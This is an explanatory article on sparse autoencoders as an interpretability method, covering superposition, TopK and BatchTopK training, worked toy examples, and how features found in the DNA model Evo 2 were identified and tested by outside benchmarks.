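# Sparse autoencoders on genomics models and image generators

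## Sparse autoencoders, DNA models and image generators

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one to find out what the larger one has learned. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every position in the input, such as a word fragment in a text, a letter in a stretch of DNA or a patch of a picture. An activation often contains thousands of numbers, and reading them one at a time usually reveals little. An SAE rewrites the activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each entry stands for one recognisable thing, such as text in French or the stripes of a tiger. They call the entries features (some papers say "latents") and the whole set a dictionary.

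Use of SAEs on trained networks grew rapidly in 2023, when a team at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Cunningham's team found that an automated scorer described their features better than it described the raw coordinates of the activation, though the advantage shrank towards the last layers. Others have since applied SAEs to models of DNA and gene activity, and to text-to-image generators.

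### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is a single number in the activation of certain layers. Neurons are the obvious unit to study, and some are easy to describe, but others respond to seemingly unrelated things. A well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A polysemantic neuron is a poor unit of explanation because you can't tell from its activation alone which of its meanings applies.

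The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network can store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, meaning a particular mixture of neurons, instead of its own neuron. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) argues by counting that if a layer responds to many more features than it has neurons, its neurons must respond to more than one feature each on average.

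In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out how a network could represent more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. If a network uses these directions for features, the features interfere, so when one is active, others appear slightly active too. This interference is a small problem if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

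To show this happening, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress five made-up features into two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 also shows up at about 0.31 in the direction of each neighbour, and the rest of the network has to filter out this interference or work despite it. They wrote that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

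That question reopened in late 2026. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, blames the messy neurons of InceptionV1 on flaws in its architecture that later designs happened to fix. He estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main role, counting positive and negative activations separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in another Qwen model have a single or dominant role, though some are genuinely polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, found that across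 23 open language models, bigger ones need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

All of this evidence comes from language models and image classifiers, so it does not settle the question for DNA models or image generators. SAEs also do not depend entirely on superposition. Features may be orthogonal without lining up with neurons, a case that *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes from superposition. Elhage and colleagues also explain that the coordinate axes have no special status at many points in a network, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate there to mean anything.

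### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $f$, and a decoder, which turns the strengths back into an approximate activation $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \sigma(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* uses this pair of equations for a DNA model. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) uses them for an image generator, with a small change in where the bias enters.

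The matrix $W_e$ has one row per feature. The encoder multiplies each row by the activation, number by number, and adds up the products, which gives a high score when the activation points the same way as the row. It then adds that feature's bias from $b_e$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero, and the rest are the strengths $f_i$. In the decoder, column $i$ of $W_d$ is the direction $v_i$ of feature $i$. The reconstruction is $b_d + \sum_i f_i v_i$, which adds each active feature's direction, multiplied by its strength, to $b_d$. The dictionary normally has several times more features than the activation has numbers.

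Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make the squared reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ small over many millions of activations. It uses no labels, and the features are named afterward, if at all.

Training an SAE only to reconstruct activations would not produce sparse features, because it could copy each activation by using its whole dictionary at once. Cunningham and colleagues therefore let $\sigma$ be the ReLU function, which sets negative scores to zero, and added a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the feature strengths (the L1 penalty). This makes the features sparse, but it also reduces the strengths of features that belong in the sum. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced the penalty with TopK, which keeps the *k* highest scores for each activation and sets the rest to zero. The loss is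 then just the squared error, apart from a term for unused features explained below, and the researcher sets the number of active features directly instead of tuning a penalty weight.

TopK uses the same number of features, *k*, for every input, however complicated. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced a method that keeps the *n* × *k* highest scores across a batch of *n* activations, so that *k* is only an average. On the small language model GPT-2, a BatchTopK SAE used one feature for some inputs and more than 80 for others, with very low counts at the marker that opens a text, where there is little to describe. It also reconstructed activations better than TopK at the same average number of features. After training, the features of one input should not depend on which other inputs share its batch, so Bussmann and colleagues keep every feature whose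 score exceeds a fixed threshold, which is the lowest score kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. Goodfire tried both ReLU and BatchTopK on the DNA model Evo 2 and chose BatchTopK because its training loss was lower and the features looked equally crisp.

### A toy example

Take an activation of only three numbers, $x = (-1.8,\ 2.4,\ 1.0)$, and a dictionary of five features. Let the biases be zero and let the encoder's rows equal the feature directions. With TopK and *k* = 2 the calculation goes like this:

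| Feature | Direction | Score | Strength after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.8 | 0 |
| 2 | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | −0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | (0, 0, −1) | −1.0 | 0 |

The decoder adds 3.0 × (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and 1.0 × (0, 0, 1) to reconstruct (−1.8, 2.4, 1.0) exactly. The autoencoder has represented three nonzero numbers using only two of its five features.

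Features with overlapping directions interfere when they occur together. If feature 1 has strength 2 and feature 2 has strength 1, the activation is (1.4, 0.8, 0). Feature 1 then scores 1.4 and feature 2 scores −0.2, because the two directions partly cancel. The SAE detects only feature 1, and its reconstruction has a squared error of 0.64. A trained encoder can do somewhat better than this one, since its rows need not equal the feature directions, but some overlap is unavoidable with five directions in three dimensions.

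A batch containing the first activation and a faint one, (0.4, 0, 0), illustrates BatchTopK with *k* = 1. TopK must keep one feature for each activation, so it drops feature 4 from the first, giving a squared error of 1. BatchTopK keeps the two highest scores in the batch, 3.0 and 1.0, which both belong to the first activation. It keeps no features for the faint one, giving a squared error of 0.16.

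### Dead features and the quality of the reconstruction

In large dictionaries, many features often go unused. A feature that never enters the top *k* doesn't affect the reconstruction, so training doesn't update it. Features are usually considered dead if they don't activate over 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead when they did nothing to prevent it.

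Their main remedy is an auxiliary loss. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be what the SAE failed to reconstruct. The procedure takes the dead features with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, and lets them produce their own reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of that leftover. The full loss becomes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$$

with α usually 1/32. The extra term pulls dead features towards whatever the live ones are missing, until some of them score high enough to compete. Gao and colleagues also start each encoder row off parallel to its feature's direction. With both measures, only 7% of the features were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million features and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The cure is incomplete. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark on synthetic data, BatchTopK still left more features nearly unused when the average number of active features was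 as low as 15.

The standard measure of reconstruction is explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the SAE's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average activation. A value of 0.8 means that the SAE reproduces 80% of the variation. The part that an SAE misses can matter a great deal. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest SAE, GPT-4's text prediction fell to the level of a model trained with 10% of the computing power. Even a perfect score would not prove that an SAE had found any structure, because a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible activation would reconstruct everything with *k* = 1.

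### What a DNA model learns from

DNA is a chain of four kinds of bases: adenine (A), cytosine (C), guanine (G) and thymine (T). A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell copies into RNA, often as instructions for building a protein. In humans and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus, a typical gene alternates between exons and introns. In a process called splicing, the cell cuts the introns out of the RNA and joins the exons, which contain the protein-coding parts. A mutation at an exon–intron boundary can disrupt splicing and ruin the protein.

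Only about 2% of the human genome codes for proteins, and the grammar of the rest remains largely unknown (Shu, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *A comprehensive survey of genome language models in bioinformatics*). Some of this non-coding DNA controls when genes are active. Proteins called transcription factors attach to DNA and raise or lower the activity of genes. Each binds most readily to a short pattern of bases, called its binding motif. The TATA-binding protein, for example, binds most readily to sequences close to TATAAA. In random DNA with equal amounts of the four bases, any given six-base pattern occurs about once every 4,096 positions, so a motif match alone does not show that a protein binds there.

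A genomic language model learns from raw DNA sequence, which is first split into tokens, the units that the model processes. Evo 2, which was trained on 9 trillion base pairs from all domains of life, uses one base per token, while the Nucleotide Transformer uses six, as *Benchmarking genomic foundation models for binary classification of gene fusion breakpoints* describes. The older model DNABERT uses overlapping windows, so with windows of six bases, the sequence ACGTGCA becomes ACGTGC and CGTGCA. Its successor, DNABERT-2, builds tokens of varying length from frequent combinations of bases. Longer tokens reduce computation but make positions less precise. *The impact of tokenizer selection in genomic language models* reports that single-character tokens did better on tasks that need exact positions, such as finding splice sites. An SAE feature has one activation per token, so in a model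 with six-base tokens it cannot locate anything more precisely than to within six bases.

Models also differ in their training task. DNABERT and the Nucleotide Transformer use masked prediction, in which some tokens are hidden and the model predicts them from the sequence on both sides. The Evo models use next-token prediction, in which the model predicts each token from only the preceding sequence. A feature in such a model cannot respond to an exon until the model has processed enough of the exon to recognise it, so the feature may become active later than the exon's start in the database annotation.

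### How an image generator works

Most current text-to-image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to pictures, and a denoising network learns to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network's estimate to remove part of it at each step, until a picture is left. Stable Diffusion XL and many others do this on a compressed grid of numbers, which a separate decoder expands into pixels at the end. Ordinary diffusion models take many steps, but SDXL Turbo, a faster version of Stable Diffusion XL, needs one to four.

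A separate network called a text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a vector. In cross-attention, every location in the image grid compares its activation with each of these vectors, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes in the weighted average. A location where a dog is taking shape can therefore draw mostly on the vector for "dog". Many generators also use classifier-free guidance, which runs the denoising network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference between the two results. This complicates interventions. Surkov and colleagues found that adding the same feature to both runs made its effects inhibit each other, so they add it to the run with the prompt and subtract it from the other.

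The older design for the denoising network is the U-net, which shrinks the grid step by step along a down path to a bottleneck, then enlarges it again along an up path. SDXL Turbo performs cross-attention in 11 transformer blocks spread through the U-net. Newer generators such as FLUX use a diffusion transformer, which treats image patches as a sequence of tokens and passes them through a long stack of layers without shrinking or enlarging the grid.

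Researchers can apply an SAE to an image generator's text encoder, where each activation belongs to a token of the prompt, or to its denoising network, where each activation belongs to a location in the image. A feature in the denoising network has a strength at every location and denoising step, so researchers can draw it as a map over the image.

### Three tests for a feature

The cheapest test compares a feature with labels that already exist. Precision is the share of the feature's active positions that carry the label, and recall is the share of labelled positions where the feature is active. The F1 score combines them as a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

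$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose an exon is 200 bases long and a feature is active on 80 bases, 60 of them inside the exon. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.30 and its F1 is 0.43. Whether a score is good depends on how common the label is. A feature that is active everywhere gets an F1 of 0.67 on any label that covers half the sequence, even though it doesn't distinguish labeled bases from unlabeled ones.

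Labels can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a language model feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated scoring method gave a high score to the explanation "stop", which covers every case where the feature is active but also covers other phrases where it is inactive.

A match with labels shows that a feature and a concept occur together, but not that the model uses the feature. Researchers test this by ablation. They remove the feature's contribution while the model runs, replacing $x$ with $x - f_i v_i$, and see how the output changes. Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that is active on apostrophes. The main effect was to lower the model's score for "s" as the next token, as expected if the model uses the feature to complete words like "let's".

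Steering goes the other way and adds a chosen multiple of the feature's direction:

$$x' = x + \alpha v_i$$

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. In an image generator, α can vary by location, so Surkov and colleagues can add a feature to only one region of a picture. Both interventions modify the original activation, so they keep whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Steering with a large α can push the network into a state unlike any that it produces by itself (an out-of-distribution activation). The output may then change because the network has stopped working properly, regardless of what the feature represents. A control that steers with random directions of the same length helps distinguish this breakdown from the feature's own effect.

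### Why DNA features are harder to name

A researcher can name a feature in an image generator by looking at the pictures where it is strongest, with the active locations marked. Stripes or eyes are usually easy to recognize, and a language model can do much of the labelling. The same procedure on a DNA model produces a list of strings like CAGGTAAGT. That string is close to the typical sequence where an exon ends and an intron begins, but the letters alone don't show this, and Goodfire notes that even experts struggle to read DNA directly.

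Names for DNA features therefore come mostly from annotations, which cover only what biologists already know. A feature that matches none of them could reflect unknown biology, a quirk of the training data, or a flaw in the SAE, and an F1 score does not show which. Matches are also ambiguous, because one stretch of DNA can carry several labels, and because genes run in both directions, so the same element may appear forwards in one place and reversed in another.

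Steering does not solve the problem. Anyone can see whether a steered picture has gained stripes, but a researcher needs a second predictive model or a laboratory experiment to find out whether steered DNA would behave differently in a cell.

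## Features found in the DNA model Evo 2, and outside tests of them

The best-known use of SAEs in genomics came with the release of Evo 2, a project of the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, with NVIDIA and several universities. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, a February 2025 preprint by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, presented the model together with features that Goodfire's SAEs had found in it. The features matched viral DNA, protein-coding sequence and the edges of exons, among many other things. The team wrote in the preprint's abstract that Evo 2 "autonomously learns a breadth of biological features", and in the *Nature* version of March 2026 that it "learns representations associated with biological features". The second wording fits the evidence better, because most of the evidence consists of comparisons between features and labels.

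### How Goodfire trained the SAEs

Evo 2 comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. The features in the preprint come from a copy of the smaller model saved partway through training. Goodfire tried SAEs on several of its 32 layers and chose layer 26 because the features there looked the most biologically interesting at first inspection. This layer is later than those Goodfire typically uses for language-model SAEs, and the company suspects that the difference is due to vocabulary size. A language model may need many layers to choose its next token from a very large set, while Evo 2 mostly chooses among four bases and may need only the last few layers to do so.

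An activation at layer 26 has 4,096 numbers, and the SAE represents it with a dictionary of 32,768 features, eight times as many. The SAE uses BatchTopK with *k* = 64, so each base activates 64 features on average, about 0.2% of the dictionary. The training set was one billion activations, half from prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea, whose cells have no nucleus) and half from eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and others, whose cells have one). The prokaryotic data came from 2,752 complete genomes, and the eukaryotic data from gene-rich regions of 16 species' genomes, so the eukaryotic half included little of the long non-coding stretches that make up most of a human genome.

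Goodfire trained a second SAE with the same settings on eukaryotic DNA alone. Feature numbers such as f/19746 are positions in one SAE's dictionary, so the same number refers to unrelated features in the two SAEs.

Brixi and colleagues report how often and how strongly each feature is active, but not the SAE's explained variance, so readers can't tell from the preprint how much of layer 26 the features account for.

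### Searching for a concept's features

Since even experts can't read much from a list of DNA strings, Brixi and colleagues started from concepts instead of features. They took something that biologists have already annotated and searched the dictionary for features that go with it. They call this contrastive feature search, and in its basic form it has three steps:

1. Run Evo 2 and the SAE on DNA that contains the concept and other sequence besides, and record the strength of every feature at every base.
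2. Average each feature's strength over the bases with the concept, then over the bases without it.
3. Subtract the second average from the first and rank the features by the difference.

The subtraction removes features that are strong everywhere. For example, a feature for bacterial DNA in general might be stronger inside genes than any gene feature, but it would be just as strong between genes, so its difference would be close to zero.

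For exons and introns the team used a weighted sum in place of the plain difference:

$$\sum_i f_i\,(4m_i - 3)$$

Here *i* counts bases, $f_i$ is the strength of one feature at base *i*, and $m_i$ is 1 if the base carries the label and 0 if it doesn't. The weight is 1 on labelled bases and −3 elsewhere, so activity on an unlabelled base lowers the score three times as much as the same activity on a labelled base raises it. A feature that always has the same strength when active gets a positive score only if its precision is above 0.75.

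Take a sequence of ten bases in which bases 4 to 7 belong to an exon, and four invented features:

| Feature | Strength at bases 1 to 10 | Difference in means | Weighted sum | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 2 2 2 2 2 2 2 2 2 | 0 | −28 | 0.57 |
| B | 0 0 0 0 3 3 3 1 0 0 | 2.08 | 6 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 0 0 0 0 0 8 0 0 0 | 2.00 | 8 | 0.40 |
| D | 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 1.00 | 4 | 1.00 |

For feature B, the three exon bases add 3 each and base 8 subtracts 3, for a total of 6. Both methods reject A, which is active everywhere. B ranks first by the plain difference, and C ranks first by the weighted sum. Neither method ranks D first, which matches the exon perfectly but is weak. The search is good for producing a shortlist, but its top entry may not be the best match, and Brixi and colleagues made several of their final choices by eye.

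A search through 32,768 features will return a best match for any label, even a meaningless one, so a convincing score has to come from DNA that was not used in the search. The search also leaves most of the features unlabeled.

### A feature for viral DNA in bacteria

A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. Some phages insert their genome into their host's DNA, where it is called a prophage. To find a prophage feature, Brixi and colleagues took 100 random prokaryotic genomes and cut out stretches of 100,000 bases centred on regions that geNomad, a virus-finding program, had marked as phage. Feature f/19746 had the largest difference in mean strength. The researchers then compared its strength in phage regions and in equally long stretches of ordinary bacterial DNA, though apparently in the same 100 genomes used for the search.

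They also ran the feature over the whole genome of a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, where it was active on annotated prophages, including CPZ-55, the decayed remnant of a phage. For the genome-wide plot they removed active bases with no active neighbour, so the plot looks cleaner than the raw signal.

The most informative experiment concerned CRISPR, a bacterial immune system. A CRISPR array is a short sequence repeated many times, with a different spacer between each repeat and the next. Bacteria take the spacers from invaders such as phages. Feature f/19746 was active on the spacers in *E. coli*, which could mean that Evo 2 had memorised the phages they came from, or that it recognised the layout of the array. Brixi and colleagues tested this by editing the DNA in three ways:

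- When they scrambled every spacer and kept the repeats, the feature's activity didn't change.
- When they kept the spacers and replaced every repeat with the same scrambled sequence, the activity disappeared at the first two spacers only.
- When they replaced each repeat with a different scrambled sequence, the pattern disappeared.

The activity depends on the repetition. In the second version the scrambled sequence was itself a repeat, and the feature became active again after a few copies. Brixi and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with phages and has not simply memorised phage sequences. The experiment is evidence against memorisation, at least in this one array. But a scrambled spacer is not phage DNA, so the experiment also shows that the feature can be active on sequence with no viral origin. The label "prophage feature" describes where f/19746 is usually active, and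 the feature may combine two or more things that Evo 2 treats alike.

The team also looked at the three places outside geNomad's phage regions where the feature was strongest. These contained genes associated with prophages, such as those for integrases and invertases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. The team took this as a sign that SAE features could improve genome annotation.

### How well f/19746 finds prophages

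Outsiders could test f/19746 because the weights of the mixed-data SAE are public, in the repository *Sparse Autoencoders for Evo 2*. In *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for prophage detection, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) ran the feature over 80 bacterial genomes from 47 species, containing 386 prophages whose positions earlier studies had established. In some genomes the feature was active in the prophages and quiet elsewhere. In others it had a noisy baseline, or was active in scattered places unrelated to prophages.

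They scored each method with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses the counts of true and false positives (TP, FP) and true and false negatives (TN, FN):

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

A perfect detector scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. Plain accuracy would be misleading here because prophages usually make up a small part of a genome, so a detector that never reported any would still be right about nearly all of the sequence.

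Feature f/19746 averaged an MCC of 0.636. This is close to the 0.680 averaged by a small neural network that Lindsey and colleagues had trained on Evo 2's whole activations, using labelled phage and bacterial DNA, although f/19746 is a single feature learned without labels. Much of the performance comes from processing the signal afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues normalise the scores within each genome, smooth them, merge nearby hits and discard short ones. These steps raised the neural network's MCC from 0.439 to 0.680.

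Existing tools still do better than the feature. geNomad, whose labels Brixi and colleagues had used to choose the feature, scored 0.794. ProkBERT-mini, a DNA model with 110 million parameters trained only on DNA from bacteria and viruses, scored 0.658. That is slightly above the feature, which comes from a model more than sixty times as large.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the results may be uneven because Evo 2 had too little training on some groups of bacteria, or because it spreads its prophage signal over several interacting parts of the network, of which f/19746 captures only one.

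Their benchmark, LAMBDA, is also relevant to the integrases that Brixi and colleagues found. The DNA models in LAMBDA flagged 305 regions that the reference annotations did not list. The team reviewed all of them by hand and judged 22 to be likely phages and 92 to be possible ones. The other 191 had only a weak phage signal, belonged to another kind of mobile DNA, or were unlikely to be phages. An integrase beside an active feature is weak evidence of a prophage, because other mobile elements often share the same machinery for inserting themselves. But the 22 likely phages suggest that the reference annotations are incomplete and that some apparent false alarms are correct.

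### Genes, exons and introns

In *E. coli*, Brixi and colleagues found features for stretches of DNA that encode proteins, for the gaps between genes, and for two kinds of RNA that cells use to build proteins. Some of the gene features respond only to genes that run in one direction. Labels for all of these already exist, so a simple way to check the features is to measure their average strength on each kind of label.

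Human genes are harder because introns interrupt them. The team applied the weighted sum to 50 exon-rich segments of human chromosome 1, each 8,192 bases long. They took the top 20 features in each segment, looked at those that appeared most often, and chose one for each of four concepts. To score these four features, they sampled 1,000 human genes with at least five exons and counted every base where a feature had any activity.

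| Feature | Concept | Bases that counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| f/15680 | Coding sequence | Every annotated coding base |
| f/28339 | Intron | Every annotated intron base |
| f/1050 | Start of an exon after an intron | First 25 bases of the exon |
| f/25666 | End of an exon before an intron | Last base of the exon |

Feature f/15680 is also active on bacterial genes, which Brixi and colleagues read as a sign of a shared representation of coding sequence across very different organisms. Feature f/25666 is active at the last base of an exon. Evo 2 processes DNA in order and hasn't yet reached the intron at that point, so the feature must reflect a prediction that the exon is about to end.

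The scores for the two edge features are not fully independent tests, because the team changed the labels after the search. In the search, the labels covered the first 50 and the last 50 bases of each exon. For scoring, the team shortened the first label to 25 bases, "in consideration of the firing patterns of the feature", and the second to a single base. Shortening a label can raise F1 sharply. For example, a feature that is active on exactly the last base of every exon has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.02 and an F1 of 0.04 against a label that covers the last 50 bases, but an F1 of 1 against a one-base label. The narrow label may well be the right description of such a feature, but the score isn't an outside test if the label was chosen to fit the feature.

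Brixi and colleagues plot precision, recall and F1 for each of the four features in a supplementary figure. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer*, a website that displays features along about 100 genomes, mentions "very high F1 scores" for many features in bacteria but doesn't give the scores.

The team tested whether the exon features carried over to a new species by applying them to DNA from the woolly mammoth, whose genome was not in Evo 2's training data. The features marked out exons and introns there too, but the test covered only one gene, PDK3, and the exon positions came from matching the mammoth's DNA to that of the African elephant. The elephant genome was in Evo 2's training data, though not in the SAE's. Because the two animals are close relatives, Evo 2 had in effect been trained on a near copy of the gene. A stronger test would use many genes from a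 species with no close relative in the training data.

### A feature for damaging mutations

Cells read coding DNA in groups of three bases, called codons. A mutation that inserts or deletes a number of bases that isn't a multiple of three changes every later codon. This frameshift usually ruins the protein. A premature stop mutation creates a codon that ends the protein too early. Other mutations swap a single base, which may change one building block of the protein (a nonsynonymous mutation) or none (a synonymous one).

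Brixi and colleagues looked in the eukaryotes-only SAE for a feature that would distinguish frameshifts and premature stops from synonymous and nonsynonymous changes. They introduced each kind of mutation into 100 human coding sequences and listed the 20 features whose mean strength changed most for each kind. Three features appeared in the lists for both frameshifts and premature stops but in neither of the other two lists. The team chose one of them, f/24278, for further study.

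This feature was selected by the best-designed procedure in the preprint. The exclusion step rules out features that respond to any change in the sequence, and the scores come from a separate set of 500 sequences. The scoring rule is generous, though, because it counts a true positive if the feature is active anywhere in the 100 bases after a mutation. A feature active at random on 0.2% of bases, the average for the dictionary, would pass that test about 18% of the time.

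Counting activity within a window after the mutation is reasonable, because a frameshift only becomes detectable after a few altered codons. The important comparison is with how often the feature is active in the same window after a harmless mutation. Brixi and colleagues show that the feature responds more to frameshifts than to milder mutations, which random activity wouldn't explain. High recall under this rule still wouldn't mean that the feature can locate a mutation precisely.

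The public repository contains the mixed-data SAE but not the eukaryotes-only one, so outsiders can't use it to test f/24278 the way Lindsey and colleagues tested f/19746.

### Protein shapes and binding motifs

Parts of a protein chain fold into standard shapes, chiefly the coiled α-helix and the flatter β-sheet. DNA determines the chain, and so indirectly determines the shapes. To find features that track these shapes, Brixi and colleagues took the predicted structures of *E. coli* proteins from the AlphaFold database, labelled the helices and sheets with a standard algorithm, and mapped the labels back onto the DNA. For every coding sequence, they calculated the correlation between each feature's strength and the labels. Feature f/28741 had the highest average correlation with helices, and f/22326 had the highest with sheets.

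In the preprint's pictures, these features line up impressively well with the helices and sheets of folded proteins. To make the pictures, the team averaged each feature's activation over each codon, smoothed the result along the chain and capped the colour scale at a low value. The average correlation is better evidence, but the team calculated it on the same coding sequences it used to choose the features. Helices and sheets also favour different amino acids, and so different codons. A feature that only tracked the mix of codons would therefore correlate with helices and sheets too, and confounds of this type have mattered in other DNA models.

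The search for binding motifs worked the other way round, from features to concepts. The team took 1,000 random human promoters, defined as the 1,000 bases before the point where a gene's RNA copy begins, and collected a 31-base window around every position where a feature was active. They kept features that were active in at least 50 promoters and discarded the most repetitive quarter of the windows. Then they lined up each feature's windows and measured how consistent each position was, using its information content:

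$$IC = 2 + \sum_{b} p_b \log_2 p_b$$

The sum runs over the four bases, and $p_b$ is the share of windows with base *b* at that position. The information content is 2 bits if every window has the same base there, 1 bit if two bases are equally common and the others never occur, and 0 if all four are equally common. A feature that responds to a binding motif should produce a short run of positions with high values. The team ranked features by the height and shape of these peaks, picked some by hand, and compared them with a database of known human and mouse motifs. Several closely resembled the motifs of known transcription factors.

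The method works well for finding examples, but it can't show how common they are. Brixi and colleagues don't report how many of the features that passed their filters matched a known motif, or how many matches the same procedure would find in shuffled promoters.

### Comparison with Evo 2's raw activations

These results don't show that the SAE was needed, because some of the 4,096 numbers in the original activation might match exons or prophages equally well. Goodfire's blog post describes a large-scale comparison of features with known concepts, but a comparison with those 4,096 numbers came later.

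*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compares SAE features with raw activations on a benchmark of human genome annotations, with Evo 2 as the main test case. The SAE features were more interpretable in 42 of 55 evaluations (76%), with an F1 above 0.7 in 26 of those 42. This is the best evidence so far that the decomposition improves on the raw activations, but the SAE had no advantage in the other 13 evaluations.

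Part of such an advantage may come just from having more features to choose from, since a dictionary eight times the size of the activation has eight times as many candidates for the best match. Choosing the features on one set of sequences and scoring them on another removes most of this effect.

The study also found the clearest features in Evo 2's intermediate layers, which suggests that layer 26 of 32, which Goodfire chose on a first inspection, may not be the best place to look for features that match human annotations. Training the SAE on a mixture of species helped it recover human features. This supports Goodfire's decision to mix genomes, but it is slightly surprising, since one might expect an SAE trained on DNA closer to ours to do better on human genes. Training on longer stretches of DNA also helped.

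### Filtering errors in genome sequencing

A practical task is a harder test of the features because it compares them with ordinary methods. Sequencing machines read DNA in fragments, and a program compares the fragments with a reference genome to find differences. The larger differences, here insertions and deletions of at least 50 bases, are called structural variants, and some of the variants the program reports are errors. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* (Kalra, Paulin and Sedlazeck, 2026) compared several ways of removing these errors from 50,795 reported variants in two well-studied human genomes.

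They didn't use Goodfire's SAE. They trained 31 of their own on layer 26 of Evo 2 and chose one with 4,096 features and *k* = 64, so the dictionary was no larger than the activation. They then tried two ways of using it:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Reject variants that activate too many error-related SAE features | 91.1% |
| Neural network trained on the SAE features | 92.4% |
| No extra filtering | 93.8% |
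| Random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on 15 hand-made measurements | 95.7% |

The scores look close together because 88% of the reported variants are real. A filter that accepts everything has perfect recall and a precision of 0.88, which gives the 93.8% in the table. On the subset that Kalra and colleagues used for the SAE, accepting everything would give about 93.5%. Both SAE filters scored lower, so by this measure it would have been better not to use them.

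This result probably reflects the input more than the SAEs. Evo 2 received 1,000-base windows of the reference genome around each variant, with no information about the sequencing itself. The random forest also received the number of fragments supporting each variant, which was among the most useful measurements. Evo 2 would receive the same input for two reports of the same deletion, even if only one was well supported.

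The SAE did better as a way of exploring the data. Of the 3,700 features that were active on more than five variants in the test set, 812 were strongly associated with real variants and 377 with errors. One feature activated mainly on deletions of Alu, a sequence of about 300 bases that is extremely common in the human genome. Of the deletions that activated it, 98.7% overlapped a known Alu, and their median length was 319 bases. Alu is a very common cause of deletions of that size, so it's hard to know how selective the feature is without knowing what share of other deletions of that size also overlap an Alu.

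Other features were active only on insertions, only on errors, or almost only on the X chromosome. The reference genome doesn't contain the inserted DNA, so the insertion feature must be responding to the places where insertions tend to occur, or perhaps to how the windows were cut. Some perfect scores may also be luck. If half of the variants were insertions, a feature active on six random variants would have a 1 in 64 chance of being active only on insertions, and with 3,700 features that would happen dozens of times.

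### Steering Evo 2

The preprint's most direct experiments, on CRISPR arrays and mutated genes, change the DNA given to Evo 2 and record how a feature's activation changes. They show what the feature responds to, but not whether Evo 2 uses it. Testing that would require ablating or steering the feature.

Steering would be especially useful in a DNA model because users can prompt Evo 2 only with DNA, whereas they can tell a language model what they want in words. In February 2025 Goodfire reported "some early signs of life" in steering Evo 2 towards new protein structures, but gave no success rates. It said this was considerably harder than steering a language model and needed more research. The Arc Institute makes a stronger claim on its page for the feature viewer, where it presents control over the features as something the SAE can already do.

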